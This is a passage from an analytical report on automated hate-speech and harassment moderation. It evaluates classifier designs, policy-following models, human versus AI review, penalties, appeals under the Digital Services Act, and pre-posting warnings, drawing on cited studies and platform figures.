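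Splitting a decision into questions does not reliably make it more accurate. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested ten models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, on four collections of English texts labelled for hate speech. In one version, the model said whether a text was hate speech. In the other, it answered separate questions, such as whether the text targeted people for belonging to a group and whether it expressed abuse, and a fixed rule combined the answers. On three of the collections, the separate questions significantly improved the results in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11. On the fourth, the hand-written test set HateCheck, they helped none of the ten models and hurt three. None of the questions asked whether the target was a piece of work, so this is only indirect evidence about the rule above.

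Most of the gains came from fewer wrong flags. One small model had labelled almost every comment in a social media collection as hate, and the separate questions corrected 1,255 of those errors. In 96% of these cases, the model still labelled the comment abusive but correctly answered that it did not target a group. But one wrong "no" is enough to clear an abusive message. Another small model detected 76% of the hate in HateCheck when asked directly, but only 17% when it answered both questions.

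With three of the models, the researchers also kept the single question and used a few hundred labelled examples to choose a better threshold. The separate questions did significantly better than this in one of nine comparisons and significantly worse in three. A platform should therefore try adjusting the threshold before redesigning its labels.

Separate labels still help moderators, who can see which answer led to the flag and check it. But the answers vary in quality. Every specialised decision model in the study scored above 0.92 out of 1 on identifying which group a HateCheck sentence referred to, but none scored above 0.70 on whether the hate targeted a whole group or one individual. Paschalides and colleagues warn against treating such answers as verified reasons for punishing anyone.

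### Training examples that share words but differ in meaning

Developers can make a classifier rely less on hostile words by adding pairs of training examples that share those words but need different labels.

| Abusive | Legitimate |
|---|---|
| "Immigrants are scum." | "Whoever wrote 'immigrants are scum' should apologise." |
| "You are garbage." | "Your proof is garbage." |
| "My uncle says immigrants are scum, and he is never wrong." | "My uncle says immigrants are scum, and he is always wrong." |

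The word "scum" appears on both sides of the table, so a classifier has to use the rest of the sentence to label each example correctly. The sentences about the uncle are there to keep the classifier from learning to excuse all reported abuse.

Dynamic, one of the collections in the study by Paschalides and colleagues, contains such pairs. Its annotators wrote texts to fool a classifier, then changed some of them as little as possible, for example by negating a phrase, so that the correct label flipped. A small model trained on Dynamic scored 0.85 on HateCheck, while the same model trained on two collections of social media posts scored 0.27 and 0.33. (These are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for harmless ones.)

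This large difference does not show that the pairs reduced wrong flags. A program that labeled every HateCheck sentence harmless would score 0.24, so the model that scored 0.27 was probably missing most of the hate. Dynamic also resembles HateCheck in other ways, since people wrote both to expose classifiers' weaknesses.

### Fine-tuning on HateCheck

HateCheck contains many contrasts like these, so developers may want to train on it. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) took BERT models already trained on one of two collections of tweets and trained them further (fine-tuned them) on part of HateCheck. They held some sentences out of the training and tested the models on those to see whether they had learned anything general.

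| Test material | Effect of fine-tuning on HateCheck |
|---|---|
| One of the 29 abilities, held out | Accuracy rose significantly |
| Sentences about one of the seven groups, held out | Accuracy rose significantly, and by more |
| One of the 11 classes of related abilities, held out | Accuracy fell, but not significantly |
| Ordinary tweets | Macro-F1 fell significantly, from about 0.70 and 0.72 |

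The models therefore learned mostly from sentences that closely resembled the test sentences. HateCheck's two counter-speech tests form a single class, so training on replies that refer to hate may help a model with replies that quote it. But training on other contrasts, such as negated hate and harmless uses of slurs, may not teach it to recognise counter-speech at all. A developer who wants a classifier to recognise harsh reviews should therefore include them in the training data.

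Fine-tuning also taught the models false cues. HateCheck includes hateful sentences with spaces between the letters, a common way to evade filters, but no harmless sentences typed that way. Before fine-tuning, one model rated a plea for a scholarship with the same spacing 98% likely to be harmless. Afterward, it rated the plea 1% likely to be harmless. Adding harmless texts with this spacing might have prevented the change.

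Some of what the models learned from HateCheck was useful. Training on it raised one model's estimated probability that a crude attack on men was hateful from 21% to 98%, though men are not among the seven groups HateCheck covers. But developers who train on HateCheck can no longer use its sentences as a fair test, and they need to check whether the model makes new errors on ordinary messages.

### Adapting a classifier to one setting

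Classifiers trained in one setting often fail in another. In tests by Paschalides and colleagues, conventional classifiers scored up to 54 points lower on a different collection than on their own. On its own collection, though, even a very simple classifier can compete with a leading language model. On the task of sorting posts into hateful, offensive and normal, a program that relied on the frequency of words and letter sequences scored 0.64 after training on that collection's labels. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.60 and labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hate. The comparison puts GPT-6 Sol at a slight disadvantage, because the collection's instructions are unpublished and the researchers had to give it a substitute definition.

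A publisher could use this approach for peer review, much as ToxiCR's developers did for code review, but would need suitable labels. Personal attacks are rare in reviews, so the publisher might have to write some by editing real criticism, for example by changing "This analysis is incompetent" to "These authors are incompetent". The publisher should also label unhelpful comments separately from attacks.

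The main danger is that the classifier will learn to treat anything in academic prose as acceptable, so the training examples should also include polite contempt labelled as harassment, such as "They should find a different career". If the publisher also runs a public forum, it should test the adapted classifier on forum posts before using it there, because tuning it for reviews could make it worse at recognising ordinary insults.

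### Models that apply a written policy

A platform whose model takes a written policy as input can add a sentence allowing harsh criticism and use the revised policy immediately. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one such model, which accepts a custom policy that can list permitted as well as forbidden content.

A model may still label texts by patterns of abuse it has already learned rather than by the policy it is given. To prevent this, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a small model on the same texts under policies that required opposite labels, so a model that did not apply the policy would get some of them wrong. They varied the policies from permissive to strict, partly by widening or narrowing the exceptions.

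The training seems to have worked better for some kinds of content than others. For incivility towards other people in a conversation, 93% of the model's flags were correct and it missed 13% of violations. Harassment was its weakest area, with 69% of flags correct and 22% of violations missed. On the same harassment test, OpenAI's GPT-4o made no wrong flags but missed 83% of violations. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the lead authors work for Zentropi, which offers such tools.

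Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote their policies so that the model never had to guess an author's intentions. For a model trained this way, "Allow quotations that the writer rejects in the same message" is probably a better exception than "Allow quotations shared to raise awareness", because the text itself shows whether the writer rejects the quotation.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models also work from a supplied policy. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger one got every label right for 46.3% of test inputs when it had to apply several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. This measure is strict. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies or report separate results for exceptions.

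These models write out their reasoning, and a moderator might want to quote it to the person whose message was flagged. Quoting it would be risky because OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply.

### How reliably models follow exceptions

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that putting rules in a prompt cannot fully control what a model does. Experiments support this. When Paschalides and colleagues gave seven models each collection's own definition, between 3% and 28% of a model's decisions changed. Results improved significantly in eight of 28 comparisons and worsened significantly in another eight. Even Chakrabarti and colleagues' model, which was built to follow policies, agreed less with the human labels on three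 of the four collections when it had the definition.

A classifier can differ from the labels and still follow the policy, since annotators may have interpreted a definition differently. HateCheck is the best dataset for finding failures to follow the policy, because its labels were checked for consistency with its definition.

In early experiments, Paschalides and colleagues tried a definition of hate with exceptions for criticism and counter-speech. It excluded criticism of conduct or ideas alone, as well as attacks that the writer quotes, reports or rejects without endorsing them. On HateCheck, which also treats condemned quotations as harmless, overall scores rose for three of the seven models by up to 5.4 points, fell for three by up to 2.3 points, and stayed the same for one. The researchers did not test whether these changes were statistically significant or report the effect on counter-speech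 alone.

An exception may also only reduce errors that the rest of the definition introduced. Melis and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 48% of harmless sentences that resemble hate when its prompt contained no definition, and 60% when it contained a basic one. A longer definition that exempted attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions lowered the figure to 54%, which was still worse than using no definition. Mistral 7B did benefit from the exemption, but it then missed 27% of the more indirectly worded hate, up from 19%.

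Some moderation systems don't let users add exceptions to their policies. In Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 offered no way to change the policy through the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but it was designed to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts. They point out that the systems whose criteria are hardest to inspect are also the hardest to correct.

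The strongest models now handle quotations that the writer condemns much better than Perspective did. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 on HateCheck with a definition that covered counter-speech. That score means it wrongly flagged at most 77 of the 1,165 harmless sentences. Even if all 77 were among the 314 counter-speech replies, Sol left at least three-quarters of those replies unflagged, compared with 17% for Perspective.

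The written exception may not explain Sol's high score. Paschalides and colleagues did not test Sol without a definition, and Jev, a cheaper commercial model that scored 0.96 on HateCheck, did almost as well without one. HateCheck has been public for years, so some models may have seen its sentences in training. It also contains no scholarly reviews, so even an excellent score is weak evidence that a model would follow an exception for harsh criticism.

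### Disagreement between annotators

People often disagree about harsh or context-dependent messages, but many tests don't reflect this. For example, Paschalides and colleagues dropped texts from two of their collections when no label had a majority, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

A developer can keep every annotator's answer and train the classifier to predict the share of annotators who would call a message abusive. If three of five annotators call a sentence in a review abusive, its training label is 0.6 rather than "abusive". The platform can then apply different rules to messages that divide people and messages that nearly everyone condemns.

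Existing scores are a poor substitute for this information. For each post, Chance and Chang compared scores from OpenAI's moderation service with answers from at least five members of the relevant communities. Many posts whose language the annotators considered reclaimed still got high scores for harassment or hate, while many they considered derogatory got hate scores near zero. A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that half of the community members would object.

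Predicting an average can also let abuse through. Suppose ten people label a message and only two object, both from the group it is about. The message would pass with an average score of 0.2, even though its targets recognise it as abuse. Before averaging the answers, developers should therefore check whether the people who object tend to come from one group.

### Declining to decide

A classifier can also abstain when its confidence is low and pass the message to a stronger model or a person. Paschalides and colleagues simulated this by sending GPT-6 Sol the 20% of texts about which Laya, a small, fast model, was least confident. Laya's macro-F1 score rose on all three collections, from 0.658 to 0.729 on Dynamic and by 2.5 and 3.3 points on the others. Sol cost about $1.18 per 1,000 texts, so sending it a fifth of one million messages would cost about $235, compared with about $1,177 for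 all of them.

The score depends on which second model is used. Sending the same share of texts to GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, lowered the score on one collection from 0.730 to 0.714. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and a platform would have to determine for itself how many messages to refer.

Abstention doesn't catch mistakes that a classifier makes with high confidence, which may include many of the wrong flags on counter-speech. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research showing that moderation models tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar kinds of text. A platform could catch more of these mistakes by also referring high-scoring messages for review when they seem to report someone else's words.

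OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its slower reasoning model examines. The reasoning model can clear a harsh review that a small classifier wrongly selected, but it can't catch a politely worded threat that the classifier missed.

### A minimum evaluation

Before adopting any of these changes, a platform should measure how often its classifier flags each at-risk kind of legitimate speech. It should report those rates alongside the share of similar-looking abuse the classifier misses.

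| Legitimate speech: report the share flagged | Similar abuse: report the share missed |
|---|---|
| Harsh criticism of a work, claim or method | Attacks on an author, including polite ones |
| Replies that quote or paraphrase abuse to condemn it | Quotations that endorse the abuse or use it to insult someone |
| Hostile replies that the platform's policy allows | Threats, and insults that the policy forbids |

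The platform should also report the share of ordinary abuse it misses and its overall false positive rate, all at the same threshold and with the same prompt. Otherwise it could choose a lenient setting for one figure and a strict setting for another.

The platform has to write its policy on hostile replies first. Even if the policy forbids all insults, the platform should report what share of hostile replies it flags and what share of the messages that provoked them. If it flags 80% of the angry replies but only 30% of the abuse they answer, it is enforcing the same rule unequally.

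The test messages should come from the platform itself where possible. Human labelers should see the conversation but not the classifier's answer, and developers should not use the messages for training or for writing prompts. About 300 messages of each kind would give a useful first estimate. If the classifier wrongly flagged 30 of 300 harsh reviews, its true error rate on such reviews would probably be between 7% and 14%.

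Finally, the platform should check whether a change has improved the classifier or only made it more lenient. For example, a new exception might cut the share of quoting replies wrongly flagged from 40% to 20% but raise the share of abuse missed from 20% to 30%. The platform should then raise the old version's threshold until it also misses 30% of the abuse. If the old version now wrongly flags 20% of quoting replies too, raising the threshold works as well as adding the exception.

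## Human review, penalties and appeals

A platform can reduce the damage from wrong flags without retraining its classifier, by changing what happens after a flag.

### One harsh comment, five responses

Suppose a member of the researchers' forum writes, "This analysis is garbage. It counts the same patients twice," and a classifier wrongly flags the comment as harassment. The table shows how five possible responses would affect this comment and a real threat.

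| Response to a flag | Harsh criticism, wrongly flagged | Threat, correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic deletion | Readers do not learn about the double counting unless the critic appeals and wins | Few people see it |
| Hold for review | Readers see it late, or never if the moderator misjudges it | Nobody sees it if the moderator judges it correctly |
| Warning before posting | The critic can post it anyway, soften it or give up | The sender can post it anyway |
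| Public label, such as "possibly abusive" | Readers see the criticism, along with an accusation against the critic | The target still sees it |
| No action without a complaint | Nothing happens unless someone reports it, perhaps the paper's author | The target has to read it and report it |

A platform could choose its response according to the kind of abuse it suspects. Holding an apparent threat for review is reasonable because missing a real one could do serious harm, but a suspected insult may justify no more than a warning. Holds also have to be short, because if a forum's only moderator checks the queue once a day, the discussion may be over before a critic's comment appears.

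In January 2025, Meta decided to wait for a user's report before acting on less serious violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) credited that month's policy changes with halving enforcement mistakes in the United States, while violating content stayed largely the same "for most problem areas". Bullying and harassment seem to have been an exception, since Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported an increase on Facebook.

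The drop in mistakes does not show that Meta's judgement improved. Social Media Today pointed out that when a company enforces its rules less, it makes fewer mistakes but lets more harmful content through. If Meta had removed half as many posts and the same share of removals had been wrong, its mistakes would also have halved.

### How strikes add up

Penalties can turn a small error rate into a large risk for people who post often. Suppose that a platform wrongly removes 5% of replies that condemn racism, gives a strike each time, and suspends anyone who gets three strikes in a year. Someone who writes ten such replies a year has about a 1% chance of suspension. An activist who writes 100 has an 88% chance, although she has broken no rule. Even if appeals cancelled half of the wrong strikes, her chance would be 46%. (These figures assume that the errors are independent. In practice a classifier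 may repeatedly flag one person's style and never flag another's.)

A platform can reduce this risk by separating removal from the penalty. It could hide a flagged reply immediately but add a strike only after a person has confirmed the violation and the appeal deadline has passed. It would need an exception for credible threats, where leaving the account active could be dangerous.

### Whether human moderators are more lenient

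Having a person confirm each strike protects legitimate speech only if that person recognises it as legitimate. In Barnoy's study, the professional moderators were stricter than the AI system, although people often assume that human reviewers will be more lenient.

The 863 users in the study all judged the same ten comments from AOL's website, two each for violence, hate speech, sexual explicitness, personal attacks and doxxing (publishing someone's private information). Barnoy compared their 8,588 decisions with the original decisions made by the AI system and paid moderators of OpenWeb, which runs the comment system.

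| Who decided | Share of comments published | Agreement with users' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 66% | |
| AI system | 70% | 65% |
| Professional moderators | 50% | 54% |

Of the 863 users, 523 agreed more often with the AI system, 118 more often with the professionals, and 222 equally with both. Barnoy suggests that the professionals may have been stricter because their job is to apply a publisher's rules consistently and manage its legal and reputational risks.

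The comparison rests on much less evidence than 8,588 decisions might suggest, because the AI system and the professionals made only ten decisions each. They disagreed on four comments. The AI system published three that the professionals blocked and held one that they approved. Barnoy's statistical tests account for differences between users but not for the choice of comments, so a different ten comments might have given the opposite result.

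Agreement with users is also a weak sign of good judgement here, because most users wanted most comments published. A system that published all ten would have matched 66% of the users' decisions, slightly more than the AI system did.

"Hold" and "block" are also different actions. A person decided whether to publish comments the AI system held, and a professional checked the ones it published afterwards. The system could therefore be lenient, since neither of its decisions was final, whereas a professional's block kept the comment off the site. The data also exclude comments that the system filtered out before any human review. The result does not show that the AI system would be more lenient than people if it made the final decisions.

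The ten comments were meant to be typical violations, so the study did not test harsh criticism of a work or counter-speech. The professionals approved one of the three comments the AI system had held, which is the most relevant result for an author whose comment is waiting for approval. Three comments are too few to estimate how often human reviewers approve a legitimate comment that the system has held.

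The users' reasons are more informative about penalties. In 38% of their decisions to publish, they said the comment was not toxic. In another 35%, they said it was toxic or uncivil but not enough to justify removing it. Those cases were almost a quarter of all decisions in the study. A classifier could predict perfectly whether these users found a comment toxic and still remove many comments they wanted to keep.

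### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta is replacing much of its human review with large language models. In March 2026, it announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods (Meta, 2026). By June, AI was doing half of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company wanted to move more than 90% of review for some formats to AI by the end of the year.

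The early tests Meta described in March mostly covered scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, and none covered harassment. On solicitation, the new systems found twice as many violations as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Judging an angry reply is different from judging a fake shop or a stolen celebrity photograph, because the difficulty is often in working out what the writer is answering.

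Employees have given a much less favourable account. Meta staff told the Guardian in November that the systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). Some teams had shrunk to half their former size, and one employee said it had become much harder to reach someone who could help with a complicated case.

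Meta rejected the criticism and said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be accurate, because the average error rate can fall while errors on one kind of speech rise. The following invented numbers would fit Meta's claim.

| Kind of post | Mistakes by human reviewers | Mistakes by the AI system |
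|---|---|---|
| Harsh criticism and counter-speech | 50 | 150 |
| Everything else | 950 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 |

In this example, the AI system makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but three times as many on the speech at greatest risk. The reverse is also possible, since the strongest language models handle quotations that the writer condemns far better than Perspective did. Meta's statement doesn't break down its results by policy, language or kind of speech, so it doesn't show which is the case.

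The statement also leaves out how often the human reviewers were wrong. If 10% of their removals were mistakes, a rate 13% lower would still be 8.7%. It also doesn't specify who decided what counted as a mistake. If Meta's own reviewers supplied the correct answers, a model that repeated their misreadings of counter-speech would be scored as correct.

The employees' evidence has gaps too. They described what they had seen in their own teams, at a company that was cutting their colleagues' jobs, and they gave no count of wrongly removed posts.

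### Notice, reasons and appeal

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes someone's comment to explain why. The explanation must give the facts and the rule behind the decision, state whether automated tools found the comment or made the decision, and tell the user how to challenge it. The duty also covers milder restrictions, such as showing a comment to fewer people, and applies whether the platform is enforcing the law or its own rules.

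Most platforms must also give users at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and platforms may not decide them by automated means alone. Small companies, generally those with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of up to €10 million, must give reasons for their decisions but do not have to run this complaints system. Users of larger platforms can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision does not bind the platform.

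These rights also protect targets of abuse. Like a critic whose comment was removed, someone who reports a threat can complain if the platform leaves it up.

A notice is most useful if it tells the writer what she needs to answer. "Your comment broke our harassment rules" doesn't show the critic of the double-counted patients which words were at issue. "We treated 'garbage' as an insult to the authors" would let her reply that the word described their analysis. For counter-speech, the appeal form should let the writer attach the message she was answering, because the reviewer may otherwise see only her reply.

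A right to appeal is less useful if nobody reads the appeal properly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who wrongly lose their accounts can often appeal only to more AI. Meta said in March that people would "continue to play a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts, which does not guarantee that a person will read each one. The European rule on supervision also leaves room for an employee to supervise thousands of decisions without reading the comments.

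In *Threat and Remedy*, Rieger and Haim (2026) question how effective the Digital Services Act has been so far, because its reporting requirements focus mainly on the number and speed of detected cases. A platform could do well on both measures while wrongly removing a great deal of counter-speech. The Act also requires platforms to report indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and the number of decisions they reverse after complaints, but it does not require separate figures for criticism or counter-speech.

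### Why reversals are not an error rate

The number of reversed decisions depends not only on how often a platform is wrong, but also on who appeals and how well reviewers handle the appeals. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them wrongly.

| | Wrongly removed | Rightly removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Appealed | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Restored | 200 | 20 | 220 |

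The platform reverses 37% of the decisions that people appeal, but only 2.2% of all its removals. The true error rate is 10%, so a critic could mislead readers by quoting the first figure, as could the company by quoting the second.

Changes in the reversal rate can also be misleading. If the platform made appealing harder and only the most determined innocent users persisted, it might reverse a larger share of appeals while leaving more mistakes uncorrected. If reviewers approved every classifier decision, the rate would fall to zero even though the platform had wrongly removed just as many comments.

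Meta estimates its overall accuracy by sampling the content it has acted on and checking whether each item broke the rules. This method is better because the result does not depend on who appeals. In the third quarter of 2025, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, according to figures quoted by Social Media Today. Up to one removal in ten on Facebook and about one in eight on Instagram could therefore have been wrong.

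Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also gave a much more flattering figure, that the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. The two figures are compatible. Meta removed less than 1% of all content, so even if a tenth of those removals were mistakes, the mistakes would affect less than 0.1% of all content. But people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of just 100 billion is 100 million.

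Mistakes can also increase suddenly. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A post removed during that time was much more likely to have been removed by mistake than the quarterly average suggests.

Averages across languages and policies can hide even larger differences. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites leaked Meta documents reporting that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This figure is probably the share of deletions that were wrong, not the share of harmless Arabic posts that were deleted. The documents are several years old, so the figure does not describe Meta's current systems, but it shows how badly a tool can perform on one kind of speech.

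### Proposals for outside checks

York and McSherry wrote their article for the EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that made eight recommendations in July 2026. Five concern how companies run their moderation:

- Use automation to help human moderators, not to replace them.
- Disclose when and how automation plays a part in decisions.
- Audit automated systems regularly for bias, especially in languages with little training data, among marginalised groups and in conflict zones.
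- Let users appeal and supply context, and have human moderators decide those appeals promptly.
- Assess the effects of moderation on human rights and publish the results.

The group also wants companies to hold outside vendors to the same standards. It asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation, even indirectly, and not to dictate platforms' design choices in order to favour or suppress particular views.

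The recommendation on appeals goes further than the Digital Services Act by requiring a human to decide the case rather than supervise the process. The preference for human moderators has weaker support. The professionals in Barnoy's study were stricter than the machine, and in several of the Oversight Board's cases human reviewers upheld a classifier's mistaken decision. A person who can see the conversation and has clear guidance and enough time may well do better, but a platform would have to test that.

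The Oversight Board has taken a more favourable view of language models. In March, its co-chairs responded to Meta's plan in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They thought the new systems might reduce wrongful removals and give users better explanations, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its test results and accept independent oversight.

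On 1 October, the Oversight Board announced a study of how the whole industry should use large language models in content moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board invited public comments on how the models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when to refer a case to a person, how appeals should work and how to audit the systems. Its report, which has not yet been published, will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system. That access could reveal problems that outsiders cannot see, but other researchers will be able to check the findings only if Meta allows the Board to publish the underlying data.

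Some respondents are more worried about missed abuse. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, told the Board that people use coded words, jokes and disclaimers to make hatred look harmless. An exception for counter-speech could let through abuse that carries such disclaimers or is disguised as quotation. CyberWell wants companies to account for these tactics when they design and evaluate their systems and plan human oversight.

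### Warnings before posting

A warning appears while the writer can still change the message, so it can prevent harm without removing anything. It can also work in encrypted chats, where the company cannot read messages after people send them. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people regretted posts they had written while angry or upset. A short pause before posting might have prevented that regret and the harm to their targets.

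The best evidence they cite comes from Twitter, which tested warnings on tweets that its software considered offensive. People deleted 9% of the tweets that triggered a warning and revised another 22%. The tweets they still posted attracted fewer offensive replies, so one person's decision to reconsider may have calmed others too. The evaluation covered only a short period, and users may learn to dismiss warnings they see every week.

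These figures do not show how many of the warnings were justified. If the critic of the double-counted patients had deleted her comment, the trial would have counted that as a success. If a platform wrongly warned the writers of 1,000 harsh but legitimate criticisms, and they reacted as Twitter's users did, 90 of the criticisms would disappear and 220 would change. Some changes might be improvements, such as replacing "garbage" with "wrong", but others might turn a fatal objection into a mild suggestion, as some of GPT-3.5's rewrites of peer reviews did.

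This loss would be harder to detect than a wrongful removal, because the platform has not removed anything and so there is no decision to appeal and no mistake to count in its precision figures. The people most likely to give up may also be those with the most to lose, such as a junior researcher criticising a senior one.

The wording of the warning probably affects how much criticism it suppresses. "Your comment may be toxic" reads as an accusation and gives the writer no particular change to make. A question such as "Is 'garbage' about the analysis or the authors?" prompts her to check the distinction that matters, and she can post the comment unchanged if she meant the analysis. In the trial at ICLR, specific advice led many reviewers to revise their reviews without making their scores noticeably more generous. That is encouraging, but it may not carry over to forums, because reviewers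 have to deliver a verdict and forum commenters can leave.

Warnings can help abusers too. Warner and colleagues held design workshops with 18 people, including moderators, experts on online hate and people who regretted abusive messages they had sent. They found that some users could treat a warning as a score to beat or as proof that their insult had worked. Others could keep rewording a threat until the warning disappeared, so a platform should not treat a message as safe just because it no longer triggers a warning.

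A fair trial would show the warning to a random half of the people whose messages trigger it. Judges who did not know who had seen the warning would then record whether each message attacked anyone and whether it still made its main objection. If warned critics mentioned the double counting less often, the warning would have suppressed their criticism as well as the word "garbage".
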